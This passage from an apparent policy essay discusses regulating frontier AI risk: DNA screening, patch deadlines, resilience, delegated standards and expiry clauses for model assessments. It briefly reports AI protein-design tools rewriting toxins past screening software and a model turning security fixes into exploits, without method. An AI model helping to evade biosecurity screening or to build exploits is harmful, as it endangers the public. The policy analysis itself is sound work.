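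Screening also has to be updated as AI improves. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that some screening software missed them. The software's makers improved it, but a small share of the rewritten sequences still got through. Screening is better at stopping known threats than new ones, so it offers more protection at Anthropic's lower biological threshold than at CB-2.

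Deadlines for patching software have a similar weakness. A 2021 directive gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws that attackers were already using. By October 2026, an open-weight model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Patching matters more as models improve, but a deadline set with human attackers in mind may be too long.

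Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that defences like these should become central to managing AI risk. They see alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

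Resilience is attractive when assessments expire quickly, because a hospital with spare capacity or a company with good backups is better protected even if testers misjudged a model. It also helps against open-weight models, which no developer can recall. Stocks of protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks would be useful in a natural pandemic too, so money spent on them isn't wasted if AI turns out less dangerous than expected.

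But defenders work in slow-moving organisations as well. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the resulting risks. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of organisational change, hospitals and water companies may be slow to adopt the defences they need, while a small group of attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out.

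Some harms may also happen too fast for any outside defence to prevent them. OpenAI's Critical biological threshold covers new threats that could kill millions, "with few available societal safeguards". Even at record speed, the first Covid-19 vaccine to be authorised after large trials took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Resilience could reduce deaths from such a threat, but governments would still need to know which models could help create it.

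Laws on AI developers can't provide most of this protection, because it would have to come from DNA companies, software makers and health services. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge this gap in their policies. At their highest biological thresholds, OpenAI plans to contribute to pandemic preparedness, and Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threats that concern it most.

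### Keeping the wording current

Legislators can put the lasting duty in the statute and leave the technical details to a body that can change them faster. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and the Code of Practice supplies the details. Delegation can still be slow. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for technical standards on high-risk AI systems. Delegation also gives more influence to companies that can afford to send experts to the meetings where the details are decided.

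Scheduled reviews have to be frequent to be useful. California officials must review their law's definitions every year, but at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon METR measures would grow tenfold between reviews. Companies can revise their rules much faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. This flexibility also makes it easy for a company to weaken its rules, so each change needs a published reason and a record of the old text, both of which Anthropic provides.

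An expiry clause forces a legislature to look at a law again, but it can remove protection by accident. In July 2023, US anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants lapsed because Congress did not renew them. For dangerous AI, it would be safer to let permissions and reassuring findings expire while the duty to protect the public stays in force. For example, a law could include this clause:

*A developer may treat its models as below a threshold only while it has a current assessment that supports this. When the assessment expires, the safeguards for that threshold apply until a new assessment shows that they are unnecessary.*

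This puts the burden of proof on the developer as the evidence gets older. Companies have already taken this precaution voluntarily, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The clause would make it compulsory, both when a test gave an unclear result and when nobody had tested recently. For open-weight models, the clause would have to apply before release.

Such a clause could restrict harmless models just because assessors had a backlog. EU approvals for pesticide ingredients also expire, and manufacturers must support each renewal with evidence. When the review of the weedkiller glyphosate ran late in 2022, the European Commission extended the chemical's approval for a year. A law on AI should therefore specify what happens if the assessor causes the delay. It could, for instance, require monitoring and restricted access until the assessment is finished, without withdrawing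 the model.

The law could also make assessments expire sooner for models just below a threshold than for models far below it.
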